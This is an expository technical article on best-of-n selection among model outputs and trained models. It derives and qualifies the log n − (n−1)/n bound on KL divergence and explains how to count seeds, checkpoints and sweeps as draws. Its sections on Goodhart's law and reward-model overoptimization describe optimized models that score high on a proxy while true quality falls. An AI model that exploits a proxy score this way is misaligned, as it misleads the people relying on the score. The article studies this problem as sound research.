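# Best-of-n selection: the log n bound on divergence, and what it says about picking among trained models

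## Picking the best of n as a way of optimizing

Best-of-n selection means drawing n candidates, scoring each one and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers of language models mostly apply it to responses. For example, a model writes sixty-four answers to a question, a scoring program ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Developers can also apply it to whole models. Suppose a team trains ten models with the same data, architecture and settings, changing only the seed, the random number that determines a model's initialization and the order of its training examples. The team tests all ten and releases the one with the highest score.

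The team didn't train any model to do well on the test, but the model it ships is not a typical product of the training recipe, because the team chose it through a small search over trained models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran a search of this kind in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, when they trained a network to judge summaries of Reddit posts. The results depended on the order of the data and the random starting weights of the network's final layer, so they trained it with three to ten random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data.

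### The score and what it stands in for

The base distribution is the distribution the candidates come from before anyone chooses among them. For the ten-seed team, it is the distribution of models the recipe could produce over all possible seeds. Each candidate is one draw from it, and so is a model picked blind, by shipping the first one without testing any. A checkpoint, a copy of a model saved part-way through a training run, can also be a draw, but checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so it is harder to say how many separate draws they amount to.

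The score is the measurable quantity that the pick maximizes, here the test result. The true reward is what the team wants, perhaps a model that gives customers sound answers for a year. The team can't easily measure this for ten candidates, so it uses the score as a proxy. For language models the proxy is very often a reward model, a network trained on comparisons between pairs of outputs to predict which one people prefer.

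Goodhart's law is the usual name for the problem that a proxy stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. In best-of-n selection, the problem has a mild form and a severe one. The mild form is the winner's curse, in which the top candidate's score tends to overstate its quality. The best of ten test results usually reflects both quality and luck on the test, and the luck does not carry over when the model is used. Even so, the selected model can still be better than one picked at random.

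In the severe form, overoptimization, the score keeps rising while true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers against one of their reward models with increasing strength and had people judge the results. The summaries improved under light optimization but got worse as it grew stronger, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. Selection alone can do similar damage. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) reports that on tasks with one right answer, best-of-n often comes close to perfect accuracy when the scores are perfect, but does drastically worse when they come from an imperfect reward model.

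The turning point is hard to locate because human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a synthetic experiment. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to imitate it. They called the large model's score the gold reward and treated it as the true reward, which they could then compute for any output by running the model. Plotting their results also requires a measure of optimization strength for the horizontal axis.

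### KL divergence and the nat

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the amount of optimization by comparing the distribution after optimization with the distribution before it. It can be used for methods other than best-of-n, where n has no meaning. It also doesn't depend on the units of the score, which are arbitrary and differ from one test to the next, so it avoids the problem with using the rise in the score as the measure.

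Write P for the base distribution and Q for the distribution of what ships. The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the number of times likelier an outcome x is after selection than before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, with the average taken under Q:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log [Q(x)/P(x)]

The divergence is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

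*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two outcomes, each with probability one half. Suppose the outcomes are pass and fail, and a team trains two models and ships one that passes if it has one. The shipped model fails only when both models fail, which happens a quarter of the time, so selection moves the probabilities of pass and fail from (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1/4).

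- Passing is now 1.5 times as likely as before. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and weighting it by 3/4 gives 0.304.
- Failing is now half as likely. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, and weighting it by 1/4 gives −0.173.

With two models, the divergence is 0.131 nats. With ten, the shipped model fails one time in 1,024 and the divergence is 0.685 nats. More draws barely increase it, because even a guaranteed pass is only twice as likely as a pass from a single draw, which limits the divergence to log 2, or 0.693 nats.

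The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping P and Q in the two-model case gives 0.144 nats instead of 0.131. Work on best-of-n puts the selected distribution first, so an outcome adds a lot to the divergence when optimization makes it far more common than it was. An outcome that the base could never produce would make the divergence infinite. Best-of-n selection cannot cause this, since every candidate comes from the base.

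### Why nats came to count optimization

The cleanest argument concerns an optimizer even simpler than best-of-n. This optimizer samples from the base until a sample lands in a fixed set of acceptable outcomes, then keeps that sample. Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao give this example in an April 2022 note for OpenAI. If the set has probability p under the base, every outcome inside it becomes 1/p times as likely and every outcome outside it becomes impossible. The density ratio is therefore 1/p for every outcome that can be selected, so its average logarithm is −log p.

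Keeping the first sample from the top tenth of the base therefore gives a divergence of 2.30 nats. For the top hundredth it is 4.61, and for the top thousandth 6.91. Two successive filters that each pass a tenth of their candidates give 2.30 + 2.30 nats. The divergence measures how rare the result was before selection, and it adds across successive rounds.

The measure also does not depend on the units of the score. Stiennon and colleagues point out that best-of-n gives the same result under any rescaling that preserves the ranking (a monotonic transformation). The same candidate wins, so the divergence is the same.

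A more practical reason is that a reward model learns from a particular range of outputs, and its scores are less trustworthy far outside that range. This matters most for reinforcement learning against a reward model, the main alternative to best-of-n, in which the model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Many rounds of this can move the model far from its starting point. To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from each response's reward a multiple of log [Q(x)/P(x)], whose average is the KL divergence, partly to keep the summarizer from drifting towards text unlike anything the reward model was trained on. A closely related idea is a divergence budget, the maximum KL divergence from the base that an optimization is allowed.

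Gao and colleagues found in experiments that, for any one method of optimization, gold reward is a smooth function of the square root of the KL divergence. They warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, since a model can change a great deal in ways unrelated to the reward.

Best-of-n selection illustrates that warning. Suppose a second team releases whichever of its ten models has the lowest file hash, a number computed from the weights that is unrelated to quality. That team has moved exactly as many nats from the base as the team that picked on test results (provided no two test scores tie), but only the team that used test scores had reason to expect a better model.

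A modest divergence also doesn't guarantee that optimization improved true utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* covers the case where a proxy's error is heavy-tailed, which roughly means that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Some optimized models then score arbitrarily high on the proxy while gaining almost no true utility over the base model. When the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, the best model under a KL penalty does gain true utility over the base.

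### Where the formula came from

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n first appeared in a footnote in an appendix to the paper on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to find out how good summaries become when optimized for various automatic measures of quality. They noticed that at equal average reward, people judged the summaries from best-of-n and from reinforcement learning to be of similar quality, while the reinforcement-learning model had moved farther from its starting point. To compare how far each method had moved, they needed a distance that applied to both. They proposed KL divergence in the footnote and stated, without a derivation, that for best-of-n it equals log n − (n−1)/n.

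Best-of-n looked even stronger a year later in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text browser. *WebGPT* started with a base model that imitated human demonstrations and optimized it against a reward model, using either best-of-64 selection or reinforcement learning. People preferred the best of 64 answers to the base model's answer 68% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning model's answer to the base model's 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. In log-odds, the scale of the reward model's preference predictions, those rates are about 0.75 and 0.32. Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement-learning model added little over best-of-n alone.

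The comparison between best-of-64 and reinforcement learning wasn't quite even, and Nakano and colleagues offer several possible explanations for best-of-64's advantage. Best-of-64 uses far more computation on every answer. It can visit many more websites and judge the findings afterwards, which helps when browsing is unpredictable. The reward model had trained mostly on answers from the base model and from best-of-n, so it may have been harder to exploit with that kind of answer. Reinforcement learning also needs its settings tuned, while best-of-n has almost none. The result supports best-of-n as a serious method of optimization, but it doesn't isolate how much of the advantage came from the way best-of-n uses its divergence from the base model.

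Hilton and Gao's note explains the mathematics for a general reader. Taking the best of n is something like sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution, so the argument about chosen sets makes −log(1/n), or log n, the natural guess for the divergence. Their exact answer is the footnote's formula, log n − (n−1)/n, which is lower by nearly one nat when n is large. For ten candidates, the guess gives 2.30 nats and the formula gives 1.40. For sixty-four, they give 4.16 and 3.17, and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports 3.17 for its own best-of-64 baseline. Beirami and colleagues later proved that the formula is an upper bound rather than an equality. The pass-or-fail example already suggests this, since the divergence for two draws there is 0.131 nats and the formula gives 0.193.

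The note also explains how to estimate the true reward gained by picking the best of n. The naive method repeats the whole procedure many times and averages the results, but a better one reuses a single batch. With ten models, a team can estimate the result of best-of-3 by considering all 120 possible trios. The top-scoring model wins 36 of them, the runner-up 28, and so on down to the third from the bottom, which wins one. Averaging the models' true rewards, weighted by their shares of wins, gives an unbiased estimate without training more models.

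However, the team needs some measurement of true reward for all ten. In *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues used a validation reward model trained on separate data, and it predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate true reward at larger n, because heavy enough selection would exploit its errors as well.

Hilton and Gao see the slow growth of log n as the main limitation of best-of-n, since it makes the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization. The same slow growth is reassuring to someone worried about having optimized too hard. Judging a particular pick means answering five questions in order, because each answer is used in the next.

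1. What is the base? For the ten-seed team it is the recipe's output over all seeds. If the recipe itself won an earlier contest among recipes, a base that starts after that contest leaves out part of the selection.
2. How many draws were there? Ten models with five checkpoints each, all tested, might count as ten draws, or fifty, or something in between.
3. How many nats does that make? Ten draws can cost at most log 10, or 2.30.
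4. What gain should one expect? If the ten models differ a good deal in quality and the test can see the difference, the gain may be worth having. If they differ only by noise in the test, the expected gain is zero however many nats the pick has spent.
5. At what risk? The pick may have gone far enough for true reward to start falling, or it may have favoured a model with a rare fault that the test could not detect.

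## Computing how far a best-of-n pick moves a distribution

A team that knows its base distribution and its number of draws can bound the divergence of its pick without knowing anything about the test. The simplest case is n independent draws from one base, with scores that never tie. Models trained with different seeds roughly fit that description, but checkpoints from a single run don't.

### The derivation

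Scores from different tests come in different units, so the first step is to replace each score with its quantile. A candidate's quantile u is the fraction of the base distribution that scores at or below it. A model that scores higher than 90% of the models the recipe can produce has u = 0.9. A higher score always means a higher quantile, so best-of-n picks the same candidate whether it uses scores or quantiles.

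Quantiles are convenient because a random model has a 30% chance of landing in the bottom 30% of models, whatever the test measures and however the scores are distributed. The same holds for any other percentage, so under the base, u is uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1.

The next step finds where the winner lands. The best of n draws lies at or below u only if all n draws do. Each draw has probability u of doing so, and the draws are independent, so the probability is u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·u^(n−1). The base density is 1, so this is also the density ratio:

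Q/P at quantile u = n·u^(n−1)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the same expression in a lemma about a language model's responses. With ten draws, the ratio is 10 at the top of the base distribution, 3.9 at the 90th percentile, 1 at about the 77th and 0.02 at the median. Only one shipped model in 1,024 falls below the base median.

The last step averages the logarithm of the ratio under the winner's distribution:

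D = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log[n·u^(n−1)] du

The logarithm splits into log n, which is a constant, and (n−1)·log u. That leaves the average of log u for the winner, which integration by parts gives:

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du = [u^n · log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n

Multiplying by n−1 and adding log n gives the formula from the footnote in the summarization paper:

D = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula has a subtracted term because the winning draw is rarely at the very top of the base distribution. If it always were, every log ratio would equal log n, and so would the average. The shortfall lowers the average by (n−1)/n nats, which is half a nat for two draws and approaches one nat as n grows.

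The log ratio also shows that best-of-n works mainly by avoiding bad outcomes. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on training a model to imitate best-of-n, shows that best-of-n gives the distribution that reinforcement learning under a KL penalty would ideally reach if the reward were essentially log u and the penalty had weight 1/(n−1). Because the logarithm is steepest near zero, moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th adds as much to this reward as moving from the 50th to the 100th.

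### The density ratio never exceeds n

The expression n·u^(n−1) is largest at u = 1, where it equals n. A simpler argument gives the same bound without quantiles. Suppose a set of outcomes has probability p under the base. The shipped model can belong to that set only if at least one of the n draws does, which has probability at most n·p. Selection therefore makes any set of outcomes at most n times as likely as it was under the base. This argument doesn't use the score, so it also covers tied scores and a manager who picks by taste.

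Every log ratio is therefore at most log n, and so is the KL divergence, which is an average of log ratios. The bound on each ratio is much stronger than the bound on the average. Suppose another optimizer raises an outcome's probability from one in a million to 10% and leaves the relative odds of all other outcomes unchanged. That outcome is now 100,000 times more likely, yet the KL divergence is only 1.06 nats. Best-of-10 can have a larger divergence, up to 1.40 nats, but it can't make any outcome more than ten times more likely, including rare faults.

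| n | log n − (n−1)/n, nats | the same, bits | log n, nats | log n, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 4.16 | 6.00 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 6.91 | 9.97 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |

In the log n columns, doubling the number of draws adds exactly one bit. Hilton and Gao estimated in a 2022 note for OpenAI that reaching 10 nats would take roughly 60,000 draws, far more models than anyone is likely to train.

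Teams often select more than once, and the two versions of the bound then behave differently. Sessa and colleagues observe that taking the best of n from a best-of-n distribution is the same as taking the best of n² from the original, so two rounds of best-of-10 on one score amount to best-of-100. The log n values add up correctly (2.30 + 2.30 = 4.61, allowing for rounding). The sharper values add up to only 2.81 (1.40 + 1.40, again with rounding), while the sharper value for best-of-100 is 3.62. The sum is too low because the second round favours the same outcomes that the first round had already made much likelier. Anyone totalling several rounds over the same candidates should use log n for each.

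The sharper values do add when each round chooses a new part of the output. In blockwise decoding, for example, a language model writes several continuations of a fixed length, keeps the best and carries on from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the total divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times the formula's value. A response of eight blocks, each the best of four, can thus reach 8 × 0.64, or about 5.1 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need n in the hundreds to reach the same divergence.

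### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation assumed that no single outcome has positive probability. Hilton and Gao stated this condition in their note, but language models don't meet it, because every response a model can write has positive probability. Most of the literature quoted the formula as an equality anyway. Beirami and colleagues cite six works that did so, including the summarization paper and the scaling-law experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. In a 2025 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they prove that the formula is an upper bound.

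Their proof keeps the uniform quantiles and gives each outcome a stretch of them as long as its base probability. An outcome with probability 0.2 might occupy the stretch from 0.5 to 0.7. Sampling from the base means picking a random point between 0 and 1 and returning the outcome whose stretch contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and returns the outcome under the highest one. An outcome that occupies the stretch from a to b therefore ships with probability b^n − a^n, and its density ratio is:

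(b^n − a^n)/(b − a)

For an outcome that covers the stretch from a to b, the ratio of its best-of-n probability to its original probability is the average of n·u^(n−1) over that stretch. The integral in the derivation treats points near b as more favoured than points near a, but they all stand for the same outcome, so the integral counts some movement that never happens. Beirami and colleagues show that the excess on each stretch equals the probability that best-of-n picks that outcome times a KL divergence. KL divergences are never negative, so the formula can overstate the true value but can't understate it.

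For a fair coin, with pass and fail equally likely, the gap between the formula and the exact divergence grows without limit as n increases. The exact divergence is log 2 − h(1/2^n), where h is the entropy in nats of whether the shipped model fails, so it never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows with log n. For four draws, the exact value is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. For a thousand, the exact value is 0.69 and the formula gives 5.91.

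The error was fairly harmless for published comparisons. Papers that plot reward or win rate against divergence used the formula for best-of-n, so they drew its curve too far to the right, and the true curve is at least as good as the one they drew.

### Pass-or-fail tests

The coin generalizes to any test that only passes or fails a model. Suppose a share p of the base passes, and the team picks at random among the passing models if it has any. The shipped model fails only if all n draws fail, which has probability (1−p)^n. Every passing model becomes more likely by the same factor:

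[1 − (1−p)^n]/p

This factor is below 1/p whenever p is less than 1, and every failing model becomes less likely. So the log ratio never exceeds log(1/p), and neither does the divergence, however many models the team trains.

| Share of the base that passes | Exact divergence at n = 10 | Exact divergence at n = 100 | Cap, log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
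| 10% | 0.89 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 2.27 | 4.61 |

(All values are in nats. The formula gives 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100.)

At a 90% pass rate, the pick hardly moves the distribution, since nearly all models would have passed anyway. At a 1% pass rate, picking from ten draws also moves it little, because about nine times in ten none of them passes and the team ships a random model that failed. Between these extremes, the pass rate and the number of draws both limit how far the distribution moves.

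The cap holds only if the team chooses at random among the passing models. If six models pass and the team ships the fastest, speed acts as a second score, and the divergence can exceed log(1/p), up to the usual limits for n draws. The same is true of any consistent tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the model with the most confident tone. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) also notes that ties cap how far best-of-n can move a distribution.

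Some teams retrain until a model passes instead of fixing n. The divergence is then exactly log(1/p), where p is the pass rate, as it is for any optimizer that keeps the first sample that falls in a fixed set. The pass rate is usually unknown, but Beirami and colleagues give an unbiased estimate of the divergence that uses only the number of attempts. If the first pass comes on attempt M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to 1/(M−1). A team that succeeds on its seventh run would estimate 2.45 nats, and one that succeeds on its first would estimate zero. A single estimate is very noisy, so an average over many such searches is more useful.

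### When the formula is accurate

The formula fails when several draws are likely to give the same outcome. Beirami and colleagues prove that it exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n−1) times the chance that two independent draws from the base distribution match. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, this bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. The chance that two draws match is at most δ, the probability of the most likely outcome, which leads to their rule of thumb that the formula is accurate when n²·δ is much smaller than 1.

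Training seeds easily satisfy this if their scores don't tie. If the seed is a random 32-bit number and every seed gives a different model, each model has a probability of about one in 4.3 billion. Even for a thousand draws, the formula is too high by at most 0.0005 nats.

When a team breaks ties at random, the density ratio depends only on the score, so models with the same score count as one outcome and δ is the probability of the most common score. On a short test that probability might be 10% or more, in which case the rule of thumb fails even for ten draws.

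Meeting the rule is sufficient for accuracy, but the formula is often much more accurate than the rule guarantees. For a test with ten equally likely scores and ten draws, the limit on the error is 18 nats, which is too large to be useful. The exact divergence is 1.36 nats, and the formula gives 1.40. Beirami and colleagues find the same pattern in numerical examples with equally likely outcomes. The formula stays close while n is well below the number of outcomes, and the true divergence levels off once n reaches that number.

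When outcomes have very unequal probabilities, the divergence can level off as n grows and then rise again. In one example with five outcomes, the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence flattens near log 4, or 1.39 nats, because the pick is almost always the second-best outcome. It climbs again as n nears 10,000 and the best outcome starts to turn up. At n = 1,000, the exact value is 1.82 nats and the formula gives 5.91.

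The same thing happens with real prompts. Beirami and colleagues used Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google language model, and scored its responses by how likely the model was to write them. The model gives few different answers to "What is the capital of France?", and for that question the formula was already loose at around twenty draws.

The divergence also levels off under soft best-of-n, which picks among the n candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to win. As n grows, the distribution of the pick approaches a fixed target. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) points out that the log n bound becomes very loose once n is far above e^D, where D is the target's divergence from the base. If D is 3 nats, e^D is only about 20 candidates.

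### An estimator for the cases in between

To handle bases with a few likely outcomes, Beirami and colleagues treat the top outcome exactly and apply the continuous formula to everything below it. If the top outcome has probability ε under the base, it occupies the quantiles from 1−ε to 1, and the divergence is at most:

d(ε) = (1−ε)^n · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n] · log{[1 − (1−ε)^n]/ε}

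The first part is the earlier integral, taken only up to 1−ε. The second is the exact contribution of an outcome that has probability ε before selection and 1 − (1−ε)^n after it.

Someone who runs best-of-n usually doesn't know the best possible outcome or its probability. The proposed estimator therefore uses the base probability of the outcome that won, and averages d over repeated picks. For the fair coin with ten draws, the estimate is 0.687 nats when the winner passes, compared with an exact value of 0.685 and a formula value of 1.40.

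Beirami and colleagues prove that d is an upper bound on the divergence when ε is the probability of the best possible outcome. When ε is the winner's own probability, they prove only that the estimate lies between zero and the formula. They conjecture that the estimate's average is also an upper bound, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials are consistent with this. The estimate can vary a lot from one pick to the next if the winner is sometimes a common outcome and sometimes a rare one.

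We can get ε directly from a language model that exposes its token probabilities, but nobody can compute the probability that a training recipe produces one particular set of weights. If the models are picked using a test with a top mark, we can estimate ε from past runs instead. Suppose past runs show that 30% of a recipe's models get every question right on a short test, and the team picks at random among those with full marks. Setting ε to 0.3 with ten draws gives a bound of 1.09 nats, compared with 1.20 from the pass-rate cap log(1/0.3) and 1.40 from the formula. Because the 30% is an estimate, any error in it also affects the bound.

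Ranks can also be used to estimate the density ratio of a single candidate. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) need this ratio to predict from logged data how well best-of-n would do, and they often can't see the probabilities a commercial model assigns to its responses. They draw m extra samples from the base and count the number L that score below the candidate. If none of the extra samples duplicates the candidate, the estimate is n times the fraction of possible groups of n−1 extra samples in which every member scores lower than the candidate. For example, suppose a model outscores 15 of 20 extra models. For best-of-3, it beats both members of 105 of the 190 possible pairs, so the estimated ratio is 3 × 105/190, or about 1.66. The estimate is unbiased whenever m is at least n−1.

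### The ceiling on the win rate

The win rate is the probability that the selected outcome scores higher than a fresh draw from the base, with a tie counting as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most n/(n+1). The pick is the best of n independent draws, and its opponent is one more. Without ties, each of these n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent beats the pick with probability 1/(n+1). The bound is 67% for two draws, 91% for ten and 98.5% for sixty-four.

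Ties lower the win rate. In the fair-coin example it never exceeds 75%, because even a pick that always passes only ties when its opponent passes. The reduction is at most (n−1)/2 times the chance that two draws coincide, which is the sum of the squared outcome probabilities. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) uses the same sum to bound the difference between win rates with discrete outcomes and with continuous ones.

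These win rates are for the same score used to pick the answer. People preferred *WebGPT*'s best-of-64 answers to the base model's only 68% of the time, although those answers could score higher on the reward model up to 98.5% of the time.

Win rates let us compare best-of-n with retraining until a model passes. A team that accepts the first model scoring in the top tenth of the base distribution trains ten models on average, and the accepted model beats a fresh draw 95% of the time, at a divergence of 2.30 nats. Best-of-19 has the same win rate at 2.00 nats but always requires training nineteen models. Beirami and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that best-of-n achieves a higher win rate for a given divergence, while drawing until a pass achieves a higher win rate for a given amount of computation. Teams will often care more about computation when every draw is an expensive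 training run.

### Other ways to measure the same pick

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the bound without assuming, as Beirami and colleagues did, that scores are distinct and the set of outcomes is finite. The proof uses a result by Alfréd Rényi that the sorted scores (order statistics) of any n draws can be written as an increasing function of n sorted draws from the standard exponential distribution. For the exponential, the divergence between the largest of n draws and a single draw is exactly log n − (n−1)/n, and a change of variable turns the integral for this divergence into the one over quantiles.

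The rest follows from the data processing inequality: applying the same operation to two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them. Turning exponential draws into scores, and scores into outcomes, is such an operation. If each step is reversible, the divergence doesn't change and the formula is exact. If the steps merge different values, as a pass-or-fail test does, the divergence decreases.

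When scores can tie, Mroueh requires that the winner, given its score, be distributed like an ordinary draw from the base with that score. Random tie-breaking satisfies this condition. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows why the quantile picture still holds with ties. Breaking ties at random gives the same order as assigning each tied candidate a random position within the range of quantiles its score occupies. The candidate with the highest position wins, as in the case without ties.

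The same proof bounds other measures of distance, including a family that Rényi introduced. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, gives more weight to large density ratios as α grows, and for best-of-n it is at most:

[1/(α−1)] · log{n^α/[α(n−1) + 1]}

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL formula. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the density ratio averaged over winners. As α grows without limit, it approaches log n, the logarithm of the largest possible density ratio. For ten draws, the three values are 1.40, 1.66 and 2.30 nats. Selection therefore makes winning outcomes about 4 times likelier by the geometric mean and 5.3 times likelier by the ordinary mean, and it makes no outcome more than 10 times likelier.

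Mroueh also bounds the KL divergence in the other direction, D(P‖Q), which he calls the forward KL. The bound is n − 1 − log n, which grows almost in proportion to n. It is 6.70 nats for ten draws and 94.4 for a hundred. This divergence averages over the base distribution, so it is large when selection nearly eliminates outcomes that were common. It matters to someone who sees only shipped models and wants to know what the recipe normally produces. Half of the models the recipe produces are below its median, but with best-of-10 only about one in a thousand shipped models is.

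Total variation, the largest change in the probability of any single event, may be easier to picture. For ten draws it is at most 0.70. The event that changes most is landing above roughly the 77th percentile, which has a probability of 23% for a random draw and 92% for the best of ten.

### Choosing which number to use

1. Start with log n. It needs only a count of the draws, provided each draw comes from the base. Keep it if the draws may resemble one another, if a person can overrule the scores, if there were several rounds of selection to add up, or if the question concerns one particular outcome.
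2. If the draws are independent and come from the same base, subtract (n−1)/n. For two draws this lowers the figure from 0.69 to 0.19 nats, and for a thousand it lowers it from 6.91 to 5.91.
3. Check for ties. If a share p of the base reaches the pass mark or the top mark, and the team chooses blindly among the models that reach it, use log(1/p) whenever it is the smaller number. A preference that settles the ties, even an informal one, rules this out.
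4. Use the estimator d(ε) if the winner's base probability is available and n·ε is above about 1. With ten draws and ε = 0.1, it differs from the formula by only 0.02 nats, so for rarer outcomes the formula will do.
5. Keep the direction of the error in mind. The bounds in steps 1 to 3 can overstate the movement, so they can support a claim that a pick moved the distribution only a little. A team that wants to show it pushed hard needs an exact calculation, like the one for a known pass rate.

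## Counting seeds, checkpoints and sweeps as draws

Responses to a prompt have an obvious base, the model that wrote them. Trained models often don't. A team may be choosing among eight seeds, twenty checkpoints from each and a handful of learning rates, and no single distribution produced all of those candidates. The simplest remedy is to take a blind pick as the base. Someone who has seen no results chooses one of the n candidates at random, each with chance 1/n. If candidate i has distribution P_i, the blind pick has distribution:

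P = (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_n)/n

For eight seeds of one recipe, every P_i is the same and P is the recipe's output, as before. For a sweep over learning rates, P is a mixture with equal weight on each rate. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) similarly defines its base as a "reward-blind" policy, which may depend on the prompt and on which responses annotators compared, but not on how good the responses are.

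### Why log n holds for any candidates

The argument that capped the density ratio for draws from a single base also works here. The winner can be in a set S of models, for instance all models with a certain fault, only if at least one candidate is. The chance of that is at most the sum of the candidates' separate chances:

Pr(winner in S) ≤ P_1(S) + P_2(S) + … + P_n(S) = n · P(S)

Measured from the blind pick, then, the density ratio is still at most n and the KL divergence at most log n.

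Suppose three of eight runs used old training data, which gives a model the fault 2% of the time, and five used new data, which gives it 10% of the time. A model picked at random has a 7% chance of the fault. The eight chances sum to 56%, so no selection method can raise the chosen model's chance of the fault above 56%, which is eight times 7%.

The candidates don't have to be independent or have the same distribution, and as before, the argument holds for any way of choosing. Shipping a random one of the top m candidates lowers the limit on the ratio to n/m, because each shortlisted candidate has only a 1/m chance of shipping. If we pick at random among the five best of 160, the divergence is at most log 32, or 3.47 nats.

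*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) surveys the statistics of reused data, where a similar limit appears. If the output of an analysis fits into k bits, seeing it can multiply the small probability of an event in the data by at most 2^k on average. Naming one winner out of 160 takes 7.3 bits, so the limit is a factor of 160.

The proof requires the shipped model to be one of the candidates. If a team averages the weights of its three best checkpoints and ships the result, that model wasn't a candidate. The team can still use the bound by counting every possible average of three checkpoints as a candidate, but 160 checkpoints give 669,920 such averages, which raises the bound from 5.1 nats to 13.4.

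### Why the sharper formula needs independent, identical draws

If n candidates are drawn independently from one distribution, the chance that at least one lands in a set of probability p is exactly 1 − (1−p)^n. For ten draws and the top tenth of the base distribution, that is 65%, compared with 100% if the separate chances are added. This kind of shortfall accounts for the subtracted term in the divergence formula log n − (n−1)/n.

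With other kinds of candidates, the divergence can reach the full log n. Suppose a team sweeps ten learning rates and the same one always wins. A blind pick has a one-in-ten chance of using that rate, while the shipped model always uses it. If the ten rates give recognizably different models, the divergence is exactly log 10, or 2.30 nats, so the sharper formula's 1.40 is too low.

The formula can also fail when candidates have identical distributions but depend on one another. Suppose one of two runs always lands in the top half of the recipe's output and the other in the bottom half, with a coin flip deciding which is which. Each run alone is an ordinary draw, but the better one is always in the top half, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, where the formula gives 0.19.

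The formula can also greatly overestimate the divergence. If all ten candidates are copies of one model, picking among them changes nothing, so the divergence is zero.

### Seeds

Eight runs that differ only in their seed are independent draws from the recipe, so the distribution of the best run diverges from the recipe's distribution by at most 2.08 nats under the log n bound and 1.20 under the sharper formula.

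The team normally scores all eight models on one test, so the scores are correlated. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) studies K models scored on a shared validation set and treats the scores as dependent for that reason. The models still count as eight draws, because once the test is fixed they are independent and each score is a fixed function of its model.

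If all eight runs fine-tune the same pretrained model, they are independent given that model, and the base distribution is the distribution of models the recipe produces from it. If the team fixed a bug after the fourth run, the runs come from two recipes, and only the log 8 ≈ 2.08 nat bound applies.

### Sweeps and unequal weights

Choosing the best of twelve configurations in a sweep diverges by at most log 12, or 2.48 nats, from picking one of the twelve at random. Few teams would pick at random, though, and without the sweep most would probably have used their default.

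The bound extends to a blind pick that chooses candidate i with probability w_i. The winner can be candidate i and lie in S only if candidate i lies in S, so this event has probability at most P_i(S). Under the blind pick, the same event has probability w_i · P_i(S). The ratio of the first probability to the second is therefore at most 1/w_i, and the divergence is at most the average of log(1/w_i), weighted by how often each candidate wins.

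Suppose the base gives the default half the weight and splits the other half equally among nine alternatives. Shipping the default then contributes at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to that average, and shipping an alternative contributes at most log 18, or 2.89 nats. The team has to fix the weights before it sees any scores. If it gives the default all the weight, the bound for an alternative becomes infinite, because the alternative may produce models the default never would.

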